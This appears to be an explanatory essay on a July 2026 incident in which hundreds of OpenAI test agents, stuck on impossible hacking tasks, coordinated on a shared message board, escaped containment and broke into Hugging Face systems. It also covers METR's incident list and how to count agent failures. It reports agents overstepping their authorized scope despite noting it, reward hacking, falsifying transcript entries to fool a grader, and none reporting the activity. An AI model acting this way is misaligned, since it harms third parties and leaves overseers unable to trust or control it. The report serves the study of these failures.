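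Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it supplied free computing credits and could remove non-public information from their report.

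Many agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another on a shared server that supplied their software. One agent set up the main message board on 8 July, and over the next five days about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Containment also failed, and agents reached the internet.

About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental OpenAI model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in groups, and never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

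Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. They went from one worker to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

### Why they attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task without breaking into its target. But they had also read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated grader would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They wanted to know how the grader worked, and thought Hugging Face might have records of earlier tests that would show this.

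OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have got a perfect score just by submitting the flag it had computed.

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals, and used a language model to sort the reasons in their written reasoning. Most agents gave several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
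|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues had no time to check this sorting carefully. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what produced an action, as Ezell and colleagues warned. But the agents often wrote explicitly that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent judged the activity malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered reporting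 the activity to a person or anyone else outside the group, and none that did.

The attack was rogue behaviour because it broke the rules of the task, and no outsider caused it. The case is less clear for the 25 agents that acted on another agent's assignment, because that agent had no authority from OpenAI and was arguably a third party. But all of these agents had the same owner, nearly all were already trying to cheat, and the one that started the main board did so after concluding on its own that its task was impossible.

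OpenAI traces the behaviour to training, which partly works by rewarding models for completing tasks. A model can earn the reward in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a site with no setting for the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and got the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the experimental model.

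Impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. On average, each came up about 47 times as often as each of the other tasks. Agents with more time for a task were also more likely to join the board.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this well before the attack:

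| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message on the shared server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices both the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board, but the on-call team advises that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic brings the server down, and staff find that agents have gained administrator access |
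| 7 July | Security tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent it can't identify |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI points to the shared server |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July. It also says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate when it already knew what to look for.

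### What each safeguard could have done

Authenticating whoever gave the agents their orders wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI's own staff started the test and a signature on the task would have been genuine.

On 10 July an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The tokens were bearer secrets, so Hugging Face's servers accepted them from an agent just as they did from the owners.

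The agents also had an authentication problem, since anyone could post to the board under any name. On 13 July one of them admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. An agent that was coordinating others then began signing its messages with a private key. At least 19 agents published public keys that day, and together they sent 429 signed messages. But nothing proved who had published each key, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

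Tighter limits on credentials could have reduced the damage. Many of OpenAI's test environments used the same credential for the shared server, which let agents that were supposed to be isolated read and write in the same place. In June, agents also used it to obtain administrator rights. OpenAI removed the credential from new tests on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had another way to leave messages. At Hugging Face, keys taken from the machines that process datasets gave access to the company's network and code.

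Least privilege works less well against an agent that can find unknown flaws, because the agent may acquire permissions that nobody gave it. OpenAI's answer is to use several independent controls and assume that any one may fail. One control is a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI already offers it to customers but hadn't used it in these tests. When OpenAI later ran it on records of the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. But an alert helps only if someone responds to it, and the alert of 27 June didn't stop the test.

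### From attack to attribution

Hugging Face had good records of the attack but didn't know whose agents were behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events without learning which model was involved. Dubach, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, adds up the daily totals to 17,613 actions, the first on 9 July. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

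On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, while investigating the alert about its shared server, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's server, but these had apparently not been enough to identify the attacker.

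The connection was therefore made nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and it depended on OpenAI noticing a different problem. A tracing code like the one Chocron and colleagues propose might have revealed the connection sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' sessions.

Another case took longer to discover. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and gave notice of it in September. The gap between access and discovery was at least 32 days (30 June to 1 August), so a company that kept its logs for only 30 days would already have deleted its records of the access.

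### Reading 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI had kept enough records of the July attack for outsiders to reconstruct most of it. Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the main message board. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the board's messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

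Nobody could have read all of this in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The model made mistakes, some of which they didn't catch for a while, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but said they might not have been able to tell.

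Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. They had developed ways to make the record show commands or results that differed from what had happened, in order to fool the grader they expected. The cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, but more extensive falsification would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That seems to conflict with what Wijk and colleagues found, unless they and OpenAI were looking at different records.

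The falsified entries are a good reason for other parties to keep their own logs. The investigators also had records of what the agents had done from the message board and Hugging Face's logs. An agent would have needed to alter those records as well as its own transcript to hide its part in the attack.

### Bad security or bad behaviour?

People who see the incident as an ordinary security failure can point to several common mistakes. Users had leaked their tokens, OpenAI had shared one credential among many tests, and its staff had let a test continue after an alert. Willison (2026) files the incident under "accidental cyberattacks". The agents used a machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base. Willison quotes Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, who said that nobody had breached Modal itself and that the customer had left the machine open for anyone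 on the internet to run code on, which means a human attacker could have used it too.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The test conditions were also unusual. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software its coding customers use could reduce their tendency to break into outside systems during the test to less than 1% of its previous level.

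In its own summary, OpenAI described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Wijk and colleagues reported in August that many agents identified the attack as out of scope and went ahead. This makes it very hard to defend Fortune's suggestion in late July that the models may not have thought of their actions as cheating.

Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion in a personal comment quoted in Globaia's *Real-world incident record*. She felt that the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and feared that a later group of agents would hide its tracks. The percentage is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring it. The investigation she worked on found that agents rarely tried to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool an automated grader. But it also found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the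 board quickly joined the attack.

The two readings explain different parts of the incident. Weak security explains how the agents got out and into Hugging Face, but not why they tried. In early July, OpenAI found the intrusion on its server, repaired the weakness it knew about and restarted the tests, and within days agents had found another way out. Owners still need to repair weaknesses, because nobody can guarantee that an agent will behave, but an owner who relies on repairs alone has to find every weakness before the agent does.

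### What METR counts

A single incident, however large, can't show whether hijacking is the more common problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the best-known list of agents overstepping by themselves. It covers cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, it had 44:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models | 18 |
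| Anthropic's reports on its new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that reported anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the incidents from public sources happened in real use. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, which METR (2026) defines as how far an agent knowingly went beyond the limits its user intended. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

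The list is a selection. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Nearly half of the list comes from Anthropic, perhaps because its models overstep more often or because it describes more of what they do. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

OWASP's review, by contrast, starts with reports of security failures. People file those reports when they find a flaw that an attacker could use, so hijacking is prominent. An agent that exceeds its instructions without exploiting any flaw may never appear there. METR's criteria exclude an agent that a stranger has deceived, because it didn't knowingly act against its user. The ratio of the two totals would therefore mainly reflect how people chose the cases.

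### Newer counts from social media

Other projects collect users' complaints. Intelligibberish's *698 Times AI Lied, Cheated, and Schemed* (2026) describes a collection that began with 183,420 online posts flagged as possible evidence of deception by AI. A language model screened the posts, and the collectors then scored them and removed duplicates, which left 698 incidents. The number of incidents per month rose from 65 to 319 over six months.

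The Loss of Control Observatory monitors reports on the social network X. It found more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to AINauten's *Sharp rise in incidents of AI escaping users’ control, research finds*.

A rise like this could mean that agents are behaving worse, that more people are using them, or that more people are posting about them. News of the Hugging Face breach came out in the second half of July and may have prompted some users to describe their own experiences. Users are also more likely to complain about behaviour they can see. An owner will notice an agent that deletes the wrong folder, but probably not one that forwards email to a stranger. These collections are therefore likely to miss many hijackings, and they can't provide a ratio either.

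Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident*, an online registry, is better suited to a comparison. It records who acted in each case, which separates agents that acted on their own from agents that someone manipulated. It also keeps researchers' demonstrations apart from real harm. But it includes only disclosed events, so it omits hijackings that nobody discovered and oversteps that companies didn't publish.

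### What a fair count would need

A fair count would use a random sample of agents' ordinary work instead of a collection of known failures. Reviewers would look for both kinds of failure in the same sessions and report how many sessions they checked. They would also need to record how many involved text from strangers, because an agent that never reads such text gives a hijacker little chance.

The sample would have to be large. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 sessions and find no hijackings. The true rate *p* could still be as high as about 0.03%, because

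(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 5%

At that rate, a service with ten million sessions a day would have 3,000 hijackings a day.

Reviewers would also have to agree on whether to count incidents or the agents and devices involved. The Hugging Face breach is one incident, but it involved about 700 agents, so it would outweigh everything on METR's June list if reviewers counted agents. Similarly, one flaw in DJI's servers exposed about 7,000 vacuums.

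Finding the cause is harder still. In Breckenridge and colleagues' wallet tests, more models raised their own spending cap with no attacker present than after an attacker's email urged them to. Someone who saw only the runs with the email might blame the attacker for every raised cap. To separate the attacker's influence from the agent's own tendencies, researchers need to know how often agents overstep in the same way unprompted. For real incidents, they also need a log of what the agent had read and a category for inconclusive cases.

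The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, to learn what motivated the agent and how training produced that motive. Company logs could supply much of the data for a fair count, but a company has an interest in blaming an attacker for its own model's behaviour, so outsiders should be able to check how it classified each case.

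### How the claim holds up

Nobody has published a count that could compare how often hijacked agents and agents with no hijacker act against their owners, so the evidence doesn't show whether hijacking is the main cause.

A stronger version of the claim, that an agent is unlikely to do serious harm unless an outsider directs it, looks wrong after July 2026. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face without a hijacker, and they did real damage to the company. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that this was a hacking test with the safeguards off, run mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. An ordinary assistant probably won't break into another company when it gets stuck on a routine task. But the models that raised their own spending caps were doing an ordinary job, and METR's list includes cases that METR believes came from normal use.

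Yampolskiy ranked engineering mistakes alongside deliberate misuse and counted misaligned goals among those mistakes. A model whose training accidentally rewarded cheating therefore fits his classification well, and his view holds up better than the version often attributed to him.

Hijacking could still be the more common problem, particularly for owners whose agents read a lot of strangers' text. OpenAI expects criminals to start deliberately using groups of agents like the ones in its test. If they do, victims will find it harder to tell whether anyone ordered an attack, since Hugging Face's records alone weren't enough to determine this in July.
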